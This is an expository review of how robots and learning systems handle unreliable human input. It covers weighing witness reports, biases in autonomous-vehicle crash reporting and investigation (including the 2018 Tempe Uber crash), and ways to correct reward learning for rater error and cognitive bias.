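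Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out formulas for combining reports from several unreliable sources that agree or disagree about an event. When the sources' errors are independent, the reports' effects on the odds multiply. If the nurse says that the patient did not enter the east wing, her report divides the odds by four, which cancels the porter's report and returns the probability to 10%. If the nurse is less observant, and would notice the patient only 60% of the time and mistakenly report a sighting 10% of the time, her "no" is weaker evidence and the probability falls only to about 16%.

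The simplest way to detect copied reports is to ask each person, "Did you see this yourself, or did someone tell you?" Each report should include an identifier for the original sighting, so that the robot counts the sighting only once, however many people pass it on. Software can also flag reports that arrive close together in similar words. A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct detail. If a porter and a nurse both describe a patient in a blue coat, but the patient was wearing a green gown, one of them probably got the story from the other, or both saw the same wrong person. None of the robot studies tested such checks. Wakayama and Ahmed, for example, assume that separate reports are independent given the target's position.

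### When a source has no record

A visitor whom nobody knows may be the only person who saw the patient. The robot can judge the visitor's report by how reliable strangers are on average. Suppose half of them are as reliable as the porter and half are guessing, with hit and false-alarm rates of 50%. A stranger then has an average hit rate of 65% and an average false-alarm rate of 35%, and a stranger's report that the patient is in the east wing raises the probability of that from 10% to 17%. The probability for each other area falls to about 9%, so the robot should still search the east wing first but leave after one failed sweep.

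If the project has to guess the rate of false reports, the simulations suggest guessing on the pessimistic side. Wakayama and Ahmed's rover found all four rocks less often when it assumed fewer false reports than there were. It did well when it assumed the right number or too many, except when half of all reports were false, which left it too little time even though it knew the rate. The effect was weaker in the simulations for *HARPS*, where the assumed accuracy made no clear difference overall and pessimism had only a slight advantage. The simulated person's actual accuracy did matter there. At 50% accuracy the person didn't clearly help, but at 30% the robot could gain something by taking each answer to mean its opposite.

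Assuming that a stranger is unreliable does harm when the stranger is right and time is short. A second, independent witness would reduce that harm, and so would asking the stranger something the robot can check on its way, such as whether the fire door at the end of the corridor is open. Anyone who has just walked past should know, and the robot can use the answer to start a record of the stranger's accuracy.

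## Using incident reports to change the robot

A mistaken incident report can change how a whole fleet of cars drives, whereas a mistaken sighting delays a search robot by a few minutes. Before a report has any effect, someone decides that the event counts as an incident, someone writes an account of it, someone assigns a cause, and an engineer turns that cause into a test scenario, a label or a rule.

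In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and the operator who was supposed to supervise it had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to calculate her path, so it didn't predict that she would walk in front of the car. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay to stop the car braking hard at false alarms.

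### Which events get reported

US companies currently report crashes under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person keeps watch. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, if an airbag inflated, or if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the company must also report within five days if a vehicle was towed away, and it reports many crashes that only damage property monthly.

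The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. If the operator in Tempe had looked up in time and steered around Herzberg, the current order would not require a report, even though the software would have made the same mistakes. Engineers who learn only from these reports therefore don't find out about faults when someone prevents the crash.

Some minor crashes also go unreported. When the expected damage is $1,000 or less, a company has to report a crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or hit something. If a car brakes for no good reason and is gently bumped from behind, the company doesn't have to report it, which makes unnecessary braking look rarer than it is. The 2025 version of the order also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only listed consequence was a tow-away. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department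 keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and argued that the department should strengthen the programme instead of scaling it back.

The crashes that do get reported are hard to compare. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that some carmakers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may depend on an owner telling them about the crash and mentioning that the system was on. The better-informed carmaker will report more crashes even if its cars are no worse. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes recorded Level 2 systems as automated ones, or automated systems as Level 2. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drove. A company with 30 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in a million miles, but it would look worse in the published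 counts.

Two companies involved in the same crash, such as a carmaker and a fleet operator, used to file separate reports. Now one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. But researchers need independent accounts of the same event to measure how consistently companies fill in the form. They can't calculate how often companies agree if a second report is filed only when the information differs.

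California collects a wider range of events. In April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that add reports on system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles driven, with some provisions phased in later. Since 1 July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when an automated car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Only the first event in this table involves an impact.

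| What happens | Federal order | California rules |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | Report within five days | Collision report |
| The car brakes hard | No report | Hard-braking report |
| The car runs a red light | No report | Police may issue a notice |
| A test driver takes over after a system failure | No report | System-failure report |
| A test driver takes over as a precaution | No report | No longer reported |

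The rule in the last row is new. California used to require a report whenever automated driving was switched off, for any reason. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says these disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. A takeover now counts only if the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. A good argument for the change is that a raw count makes a company with cautious drivers look worse than one whose drivers wait until the last moment.

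The new rule, however, requires someone at the company to judge whether the system failed, which is difficult because a driver who takes over never sees what the car would have done. The judgement is hardest when the software works as designed but the design is wrong. Uber's engineers had deliberately chosen the one-second delay, so if the operator in Tempe had braked in time, the company could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned.

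### Writing the account

First accounts of an incident often rely on the evidence that is easiest to see. Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief watched the car's video and said that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether software or a person was driving, because Herzberg came out of the shadows. Three months later, the same police force said the crash would have been entirely avoidable if the operator had been watching the road. The video also shows little of what the software had detected. The car's laser scanner doesn't need daylight, and the log showed that the system had been tracking Herzberg for several seconds before the impact.

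Federal crash reports can contain the same kind of error. A company must file on time whether or not it has verified the facts or agrees with them. It must send an update if it receives important new information, but NHTSA doesn't require it to look for any. The company can also ask for the narrative to be kept confidential, so outside researchers may see only the coded fields.

As in Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the ending can change which details a writer stresses. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), groups of doctors discussed a psychiatric case based on a real one. Halfway through, they learned that the patient had killed himself, had killed someone else, or had done neither. The doctors kept to the treatment plans they had favoured but built stories that explained the ending. Those who heard about a homicide began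 to stress passages about risk to others in the patient's letter, which they had paid less attention to before. These are preliminary results from ten health care participants, so they illustrate the effect but do not measure its size.

An engineer writing up a crash could do the same with a sensor log. Thousands of small irregularities occur on any drive, and the engineer will pick those that lead up to the impact. The reader then sees a chain of warnings that looks obvious, but not the many similar irregularities that weren't followed by a crash.

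### Assigning the cause

People who read the same account of an incident can assign it a different cause when the outcome is worse. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigators are human too* with 212 people: 41 experts in patient safety, with the rest health workers or members of the public. Each person read three fictional hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation. The researchers varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5 and chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of them punitive.

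| | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of staff | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Punitive recommendations chosen, in total | 42 | 45 | 67 |

People held staff more responsible when the patient died, although they didn't consider the incident more avoidable. They already rated avoidability at about 4 out of 5 when no one was badly hurt, which may have left little room for an increase. The effect on responsibility was only about a quarter of a point. Lea and colleagues argue that small effects could add up, because an investigation involves many decisions by many people.

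Experts assigned less responsibility to staff than the public did, but more of them chose a punitive recommendation when the patient died (ten) than when there was little or no harm (six). These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The study also recruited people through social media and concerned health care, so it doesn't show how engineers judge robots. If engineers react similarly, they will record "operator error" more often after fatal crashes than after harmless ones with the same causes. Their database will then make it look as if inattentive operators cause the worst crashes, and a model trained on its cause labels will learn that pattern.

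A delay between a decision and its consequences makes the cause harder to find. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Once a minute, players decided how many of their five aircraft to send to each task. Scores depended mostly on when players sent defenders, and the best scores came in games where they sent them late and a few at a time. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence unchanged.

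Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong part of the system. This conclusion may be too strong, since both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, and keeping some in reserve is a reasonable guess after a loss. The researchers also inferred blame from the changes players made. Still, a self-driving car also has separate components for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. An engineer who sees the car brake too late may adjust the braking, even though the error began seconds earlier in the tracking.

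People also judge humans and machines by different standards, and which one they judge more harshly depends on the comparison. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When both had made an error, participants blamed the person more. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich's study of more than 900 US trial judges, compared a self-driving car with a car driven by a person. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving car for a similar accident and treated the injuries it caused as more serious. A company that tests with operators on board may therefore be too quick to excuse its software, while a driverless service may be blamed too readily.

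### What the Uber findings tell an engineer

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against operators' growing complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause doesn't mention the tracking fault or the braking delay, which appear elsewhere in the findings, so an engineer who read only that statement would have no reason to change the software.

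| Finding | Change it suggests |
|---|---|
| The operator was looking at her phone | Monitor operators' gaze, or put a second person in the car |
| The software dropped the movement history when the class changed | Keep one track for an object, whatever its class |
| The design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk | Predict such crossings and include them in tests |
| Hard braking waited for one second | Remove the delay and reduce false alarms by other means |
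| Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking | Leave it on as a backup |
| The company assessed risks poorly | Require a safety review before anyone disables a safeguard |

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, left the factory-fitted braking on and went back to two people in each car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Deciding who deserves punishment, as a court must, is different from working out which change would prevent the next crash.

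Suppose the software fails in 1 of every 1,000 night-time crossings, and the operator misses 1 in 10 of those failures. Then 1 in 10,000 crossings ends in a crash. Halving either failure rate would reduce this to 1 in 20,000, so it makes little sense to argue over which of the two is "the" cause. But which one the company improves matters later, when it removes the operator. If it has improved only her attention, crashes will rise to 1 in 1,000 crossings, because the software still fails as often as it did at the start.

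### From a cause to a test, a label or a rule

A test scenario can copy a crash too closely. If engineers recreate a woman walking a bicycle across that road at that speed, they can fix the software for that case and leave it unable to handle a man pushing a shopping trolley. The finding about tracking suggests a broader test, in which many kinds of objects cross the road and the simulated detector repeatedly changes how it classifies them. If each object kept the same class throughout, the test would not expose the fault.

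A single cause label for the whole event also loses information. If the only label is "operator distracted", nobody searching the database for tracking faults will find the event, and a model trained on the labels won't learn to associate the changing classes with danger. Separate labels for detection, prediction, braking and supervision avoid this problem. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* partly addresses it by requiring companies that apply for a driverless testing permit to describe all the factors that contributed to each system failure.

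Rules can reduce risk before anyone understands the fault. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways in late 2026 after some had driven through construction zones. A ban like this reduces risk immediately, but it stops the company from collecting freeway data that could show whether a repair works.

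A rule written after a terrible crash can also be too cautious. In Parakh and Feigh's game, players shifted towards more cautious strategies after heavy losses than after large wins, with no clear difference after milder results. "Brake at once for any unidentified object" might have saved Herzberg, but it would also make cars stop for plastic bags, and the drivers behind might not stop in time. Those problems would turn up in reports of hard braking and rear-end collisions, which a different team may be reading, so anyone proposing a rule should test it on ordinary drives as well as on the crash.

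### Simulating what a takeover prevented

A simulation can supply the ending that a takeover cut off. The procedure is simple in outline:

1. Load the log up to the moment when the driver took over.
2. Remove the driver's steering and braking, and let the same version of the software continue.
3. Simulate how the other road users would have responded.
4. Repeat with slightly different responses, and record how often the car hits something and how hard.

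In 2020, Waymo published every contact from 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with an operator on board. There were 18 real contacts. Simulations of what would have happened if the operators had not taken over added 29, so counting only the real contacts would have missed more than half of the total.

Simulation can also test a proposed change. Volvo, which built the car in the Tempe crash, simulated the event with its own emergency braking switched on and varied how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are much better evidence for leaving Volvo's braking on as a backup than an investigator's opinion that it would have helped.

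The third step is the weakest. A cyclist in the log may have stopped because the test driver braked, so replaying the cyclist's recorded movement would make the software look safer than it was. A model of how cyclists behave avoids that problem but adds its own errors. If a simulated driver travelling at 15 metres per second brakes half a second sooner than a real one would, the car stops 7.5 metres sooner, which can turn a collision into a near miss. Companies usually build these models themselves and have an interest in the result, so they should check the models against recorded encounters in which nobody took over.

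The simulation result should go into the database as a probability. If the car hits the cyclist in 140 of 1,000 runs, the recorded value should be 14%, because "no collision" would hide the risk and "collision" would exaggerate it. Simulating takeovers still misses cases where the driver should have taken over but didn't, and luck prevented a crash.

### Reducing bias in the investigation

Investigators can reduce several of these errors by reading the logs before any narrative. In Tempe, investigators who started with the log would have focused on the car's tracking within hours, whatever the video seemed to show. But logs have gaps, especially in privately owned cars with Level 2 systems, and a sensor can't record an object it failed to detect. Witnesses are still useful for what the car missed, as long as the investigator weighs their reliability.

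The form should also separate facts that anyone can check in the log, such as "The software changed the object's class," from inferences, such as "The pedestrian came out of nowhere." Each inference should be recorded with the name of the person who made it, the date and the supporting evidence. If later evidence contradicts the inference, the team can withdraw it without rewriting the rest of the record. The federal form partly does this by putting the source of the information and the availability of data in fields outside the narrative.

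The person who codes the cause can work without knowing the outcome, as in the outcome-blind review of driving decisions. A colleague would also need to remove injuries and news coverage from the file. Comparing the work of two independent coders would show how much the categories depend on opinion. Lea and colleagues recommend testing this kind of blinding, along with training and independent verification, but they didn't test any of them. Blinding will often fail after a famous crash because coders will recognise it.

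Severity is still a sensible guide to which risks deserve attention first. But a harmless event can expose the same fault as a fatal one, so a team that investigates only the worst outcomes will learn about many faults too late. A team could have one person set priorities knowing the full harm and another assign causes without knowing what harm occurred.

Finally, the team needs records from a random sample of drives on which nothing went wrong, because crash reports alone can't show whether a behavior is more common in crashes. Suppose the software kept changing an object's class in 8 of 10 crashes. If it also did so in 80% of uneventful crossings, the changes alone don't explain the crashes. If it did so in only 5%, the changes are worth investigating.

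Near misses help because they are more common than crashes. After a software change, a drop from four crashes to two over the same distance could easily be chance, but a drop from 400 near misses to 200 almost certainly isn't. Cars can detect many near misses automatically by recording hard braking and small gaps, so the count needn't depend on whether an operator chose to write a report. The team must still check that the near misses resemble the crashes it wants to prevent. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian and she jumps out of the way, the car won't brake hard, so a count of hard braking will miss one of the car's most dangerous failures.

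## Training the learner to allow for human error

Teams often discover a bias after they have collected and paid for the labels. Suppose 100 raters compared shirt A, which was neatly folded, with shirt B, which was folded quickly but left crumpled. The owner wants neat shirts, but 75 raters chose B because the quick folding impressed them. The team can still use these choices if it trains the learner to allow for the bias.

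### What a single β can repair

The team could start by lowering the rationality parameter β for all raters. A single β can't change which shirt the learner ranks first, but a lower one makes it less sure. Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities, that A is ahead by one unit of reward or that B is, and starts with even odds. Under the logistic formula, each vote for B multiplies B's odds by e^β, and each vote for A divides them by the same amount:

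odds that B is better = e^(β × (votes for B − votes for A))

After three votes for B and one for A, the learner gives B an 88% chance of being better if β = 1 and 73% if β = 0.5. But B leads by 50 votes in the full data, so even with β = 0.1 the odds are about 148 to 1 for B.

For ordinary slips, the choice of β still matters, and it is safer to set it too low than too high. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* proves that if a rater always picks the better option, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation at any β. But if she makes a mistake, its probability under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. If the rewards of two folds differ by 2 units, the model gives a 12% probability that she picks the worse one at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 5, so at the higher value one slip can be enough to rule out the true reward.

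A team can measure β by giving people a reward to pursue, such as "only neatness counts", and finding the β that best explains their choices. In the paper's test, seven people compared and demonstrated paths across a grid, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β gave better results than setting it to 1 for demonstrations, and no worse results for comparisons. However, the sample was small, and the method assumes that people pursue an invented goal in the same way as their own.

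In simulations, a fitted β also reduced the damage from short-sighted planning, but it didn't help with optimism, where people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. When the optimism was extreme, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally badly, so the behaviour no longer showed which one was right.

Another safeguard assumes that people answer at random some fixed share ε of the time:

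P(A preferred to B) = (1 − ε) × logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))) + ε/2

If A's reward is so much higher than B's that β times the gap is 5, the probability of a vote for B is 0.7% without this term and 5.6% with ε = 0.1. With the term, one careless answer therefore distorts a well-supported reward much less. But the formula splits careless answers evenly between the two options, so it can't explain why 75 people chose B.

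### A separate β for each person and kind of input

Suppose a careful rater with β = 2 prefers A, a hurried one with β = 0.5 prefers B, and the learner again assumes a gap of one unit. Their votes cancel if the learner gives both raters β = 1, but if it uses their own values, the odds are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1, in favour of A.

These values can go out of date, even for the same rater. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner, 2023) argues that feedback depends on the person and the setting, and changes as people learn or lose motivation.

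A low β can also hide a difference in taste. If most raters like sharp creases and one prefers soft folds, a learner that fits a single reward to all of them will treat her choices as noise and give them the least weight, even if she is the one who will wear the shirts.

The kind of input matters too, because steering a robot arm is harder than choosing between two videos. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give demonstrations their own β. Their robot uses demonstrations to form a rough idea of the reward and then asks people to compare paths, which the researchers prove is the most efficient order. It also avoids questions that people can't answer, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. No passenger could tell those speeds apart, even if the question would divide the remaining possibilities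 in half.

Asking for more demonstrations isn't always best. In the simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were accurate, but less informative when people were careless. A demonstration can reveal a lot because the person chooses it from a huge number of paths, but a careless person will probably choose one that reveals little. In a comparison, the robot can choose two options that are both worth asking about.

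People may want a robot to act differently from how they act themselves, and a learner can't discover this from their demonstrations, whatever value of β it uses. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people prefer a self-driving car to be more timid than their own driving. A learner that reproduced their driving exactly would be too bold for them.

### Adjusting β for each choice

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for every comparison:

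1. A language model, acting as a judge, reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice. It estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula turns this estimate into a value for β:

   β = logistic(k(θ − D))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly β falls.
3. The learner fits a reward model with a separate β for each comparison.
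4. The researchers train another language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The table shows the effect of step 2 with k = 10 and θ = 0.5. The last column is the predicted chance that a person picks the better option when the rewards differ by 2.

| Probability of bias, D | β | Predicted chance of picking the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 73% |
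| 0.8 | 0.05 | 52% |

If the learner treats the person's choice as nearly random, it learns almost nothing from that choice. When the estimated rewards start out equal, a choice with D = 0.8 moves the estimate one-twentieth as far as a choice with D = 0.2.

This could correct the ranking of the shirts, but only if the judge is good. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting rewards put B ahead by 1.1 units. If the judge gives every vote for B a D of 0.8 and every vote for A a D of 0.2, A leads by about 2.6 units. If the judge swaps those scores, B's lead grows to about 4.9 units.

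The researchers tested the method on text with simulated raters, not on robots. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring. The BRU set has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and the CogBias set has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. The table shows how often the trained model answered new questions correctly.

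| | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 41% | 42.4% |
| Trained with β = 1 | about 10% | 1.8% |
| Trained with variable β | 49.2% | 67.6% |

Lower fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1, as the shirt example would suggest, and so did random values. Variable β did far better on both sets, but its BRU result is no better than chance, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time. With only 21 test questions, variable β's lead over the untrained model on BRU wasn't statistically significant either. The CogBias result is much stronger. Accuracy rose to 82.7% when biased and correct labels were equally common, and fell to 53.5% when there were five biased labels for every correct one.

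Another experiment with BRU varied what the judge assessed. When β depended only on whether the question invited bias, the model was right 9.4% of the time. When β depended on the answer the person had chosen, this rose to 54.6%, and combining the two gave 50.2%. A correct answer to a tricky question is valuable, so the learner shouldn't discount it along with the wrong ones. For driving clips, this suggests that a team should distrust a comparison that includes a crash only when the rater seems to have gone by the outcome even though the known risk pointed the other way.

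The method helped only with biases that the judge could recognise. For the 21 CogBias types where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with β = 1. For four types where the judge did little better than chance, it rose by at most one point. The researchers also needed 20 examples with known answers for each bias, to find the types that the judge usually got wrong and reverse its scores for them.

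In practice, the method came close to deleting the suspect choices. For CogBias, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so a choice with D = 0.6 gets a β of 0.002. They compared variable β with fixed and random values, but not with deleting the flagged choices or replacing them with the judge's answers. The BRU judge picked out the biased answer 98% of the time, so its answers would probably have been better training data than the simulated ratings.

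Variable β is more attractive when a judge can detect signs of bias without knowing the right answer, as is often possible with robots. For example, a project's records may show that a rater saw the crash before scoring the decision, or answered within a second. A team could calculate D from such signs, but would first have to check how well they predict errors.

A related method has worked on real robots. When an operator takes over and the attempt then succeeds, an ordinary learner may give credit to everything the robot did, including the moves that made the takeover necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a model of task progress, learned from demonstrations, to find these faulty stretches. It then lowers their value based on the difference between the operator's action at the takeover and what the robot would have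 done. Across five tasks, this improved the average success rate by 24.5%. However, the method assumes the operator's action is right, so a needless takeover could make it penalise good behaviour.

### Modelling the error itself

Reweighting wastes whatever a biased choice could still reveal. If the team knows how the bias works, it can put that into the choice formula. Suppose a share f of the raters choose the quick fold whatever it looks like, while the rest judge by neatness:

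P(B preferred to A) = f + (1 − f) × logistic(r(B) − r(A))

If f is two thirds and B gets 75% of the votes, the remaining third of the raters must have chosen B only 25% of the time. The formula then puts A ahead by 1.1 units, although the same votes put B ahead by 1.1 when f is zero.

The answer depends on f. At f = 0.5 the shirts tie, and at f = 0.4 B is ahead. To measure f, the team could show raters 100 pairs in which the quick fold is so crumpled that nobody would choose it for neatness. If they choose it in 67 pairs anyway, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. Moving f by that much either way gives A a lead of between about 0.7 and 1.9 units. This is good evidence that A is better, but the size of its lead remains very uncertain.

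For some biases, psychologists have already worked out a formula. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, used one from prospect theory, a model of how people choose under risk. It changes the rewards and probabilities before they enter the usual choice formula:

- Gains count less than proportionally. A gain of R feels like R^α, with α no greater than 1.
- Losses can count for more than gains of the same size.
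- People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

In one of their experiments, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it earned 21 points on average. The logistic formula predicts that at least half of people will build the unstable tower, whatever the value of β, but most of the 50 online participants chose the stable one. Prospect theory can explain this. With α = 0.5, and ignoring the theory's changes to the probabilities, the certain 20 points feel like 4.5, while a one-in-five chance of 105 feels like only 2.0.

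Ten people then built towers with the real robot, which tried to predict which cups they would take and reach for different ones. It got in their way less when it used prospect theory, so they finished sooner. The online comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers fitted and scored both models on the same choices, which favours the model with more adjustable parameters. The robot also had the points and the chance of collapse, which a household robot usually would not have.

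Biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the learner has the right model of it. If a rater always chooses the better of two folds, the learner can tell only which one is better. If she chooses it 73% of the time and the learner knows that her β is 1, the learner can also infer that it is better by about one unit.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in a simulated merge between two cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four reward functions the learner was considering, so the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, the same as chance. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared a lot about speed. The learner's model of her included this short planning horizon, and the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of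 about 50%.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. That would be a bad idea for driving on a public road, but it might be harmless for folding laundry. They tested only simulated people and gave the learner an exact model of their bias.

### How accurate the model has to be

The benefit can disappear if the learner has the wrong model of the person. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, a learner that treated biased people as merely careless often did worse than one that ignored their behaviour. In many cases, getting the type of bias right was enough, even if its strength was wrong. A learner that assumed one form of short-sightedness when the person had another also did better than one that assumed carelessness.

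A slightly wrong model of the person can also make the inferred reward very wrong, at least in theory. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove this for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose true reward is very far from the one it infers. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose that a preference for the verge makes a driver enormously more likely to steer at precisely 3.127 degrees. This hardly affects her driving overall, but if the data contain that angle, the learner misses the strongest evidence of what she wants.

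Such a person is unlikely to exist. Hong and colleagues also show that the damage stays limited if people respond smoothly to rewards, so that making an option more rewarding never makes them less inclined to choose it:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's behaviour differs on average from the learner's model, and c measures how strongly choices respond to the reward. If, for example, c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error is at most √0.08, or about 0.28. Halving the divergence lowers this limit to 0.20.

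For long tasks, this guarantee can be too loose to use. If the person has false beliefs about what her actions will do, the divergence is at most a multiple of the error in those beliefs. That multiple is 80,000 when there are four possible actions, rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 (each step counts for 1% less than the one before).

Results from real players were more encouraging. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, but they tended to crash before reaching it because they didn't allow for gravity. The learner had to infer where they wanted to land. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the pilot less like a near-perfect one and more like the real players. But the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's location, and a household robot has to learn many. Hong and colleagues also warn that in some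 new settings, a small error in the reward can lead to much worse behaviour.

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives how far people can depart from each of the standard models of human behavior before the learner draws false conclusions. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) covers models with the wrong parameter values, such as a wrong β. To apply these results, a team still has to know how its own raters depart from the model.

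### Why behaviour can't separate wants from errors

Whether the people who built the stable tower made a mistake depends on what they wanted. They gave up one point on average, a small loss in exchange for certainty. If the robot corrects their caution as an error, it will take a risk that they chose to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observation can settle such questions. They divide a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. Suppose a householder always carries glasses around the edge of the kitchen, where there is carpet:

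| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Unbroken glasses | Sensibly, given what she believes about the floor |
| Broken glasses | She always picks the worst way to get what she wants |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits |
| To make exactly the movements she makes | She makes the most rewarding movement at each moment |

All four rows predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her in more kitchens won't help the robot choose between them. The robot also has no safe way to act, because whatever it does, under some possible reward it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

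When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help here. A program can turn the first row into the second just by reversing the signs of the reward and the planner. The last two rows need little more than a record of what she does. A realistic account of her mind is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann note, for example, that anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

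Nobody would build a robot that seriously considered whether she wants broken glasses. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people understand one another well enough in practice, but they conclude that we rely on shared assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A robot needs such assumptions too, and someone has to choose them. The choice matters most when both explanations are plausible, such as whether she likes the carpet or fears the tiles. Even a correct model of her biases may not be enough to reveal what she wants, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that several rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

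### Adding what behaviour leaves out

One useful assumption is that people are roughly competent. Another is that they plan in the same way across similar tasks, so a team can study their biases in tasks where it knows what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested both assumptions with 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid. Six kinds planned either with a particular bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, or with none. The other six were the same but also made random errors.

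The table shows how much of the possible reward a robot would earn if it acted on what the learner inferred. The averages for each group of six come from the paper's full results.

| What the learner did | No random errors | Random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumed careless but unbiased choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned the biases from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
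| Learned the biases, starting from competence | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Assumed perfect choices, with exact planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

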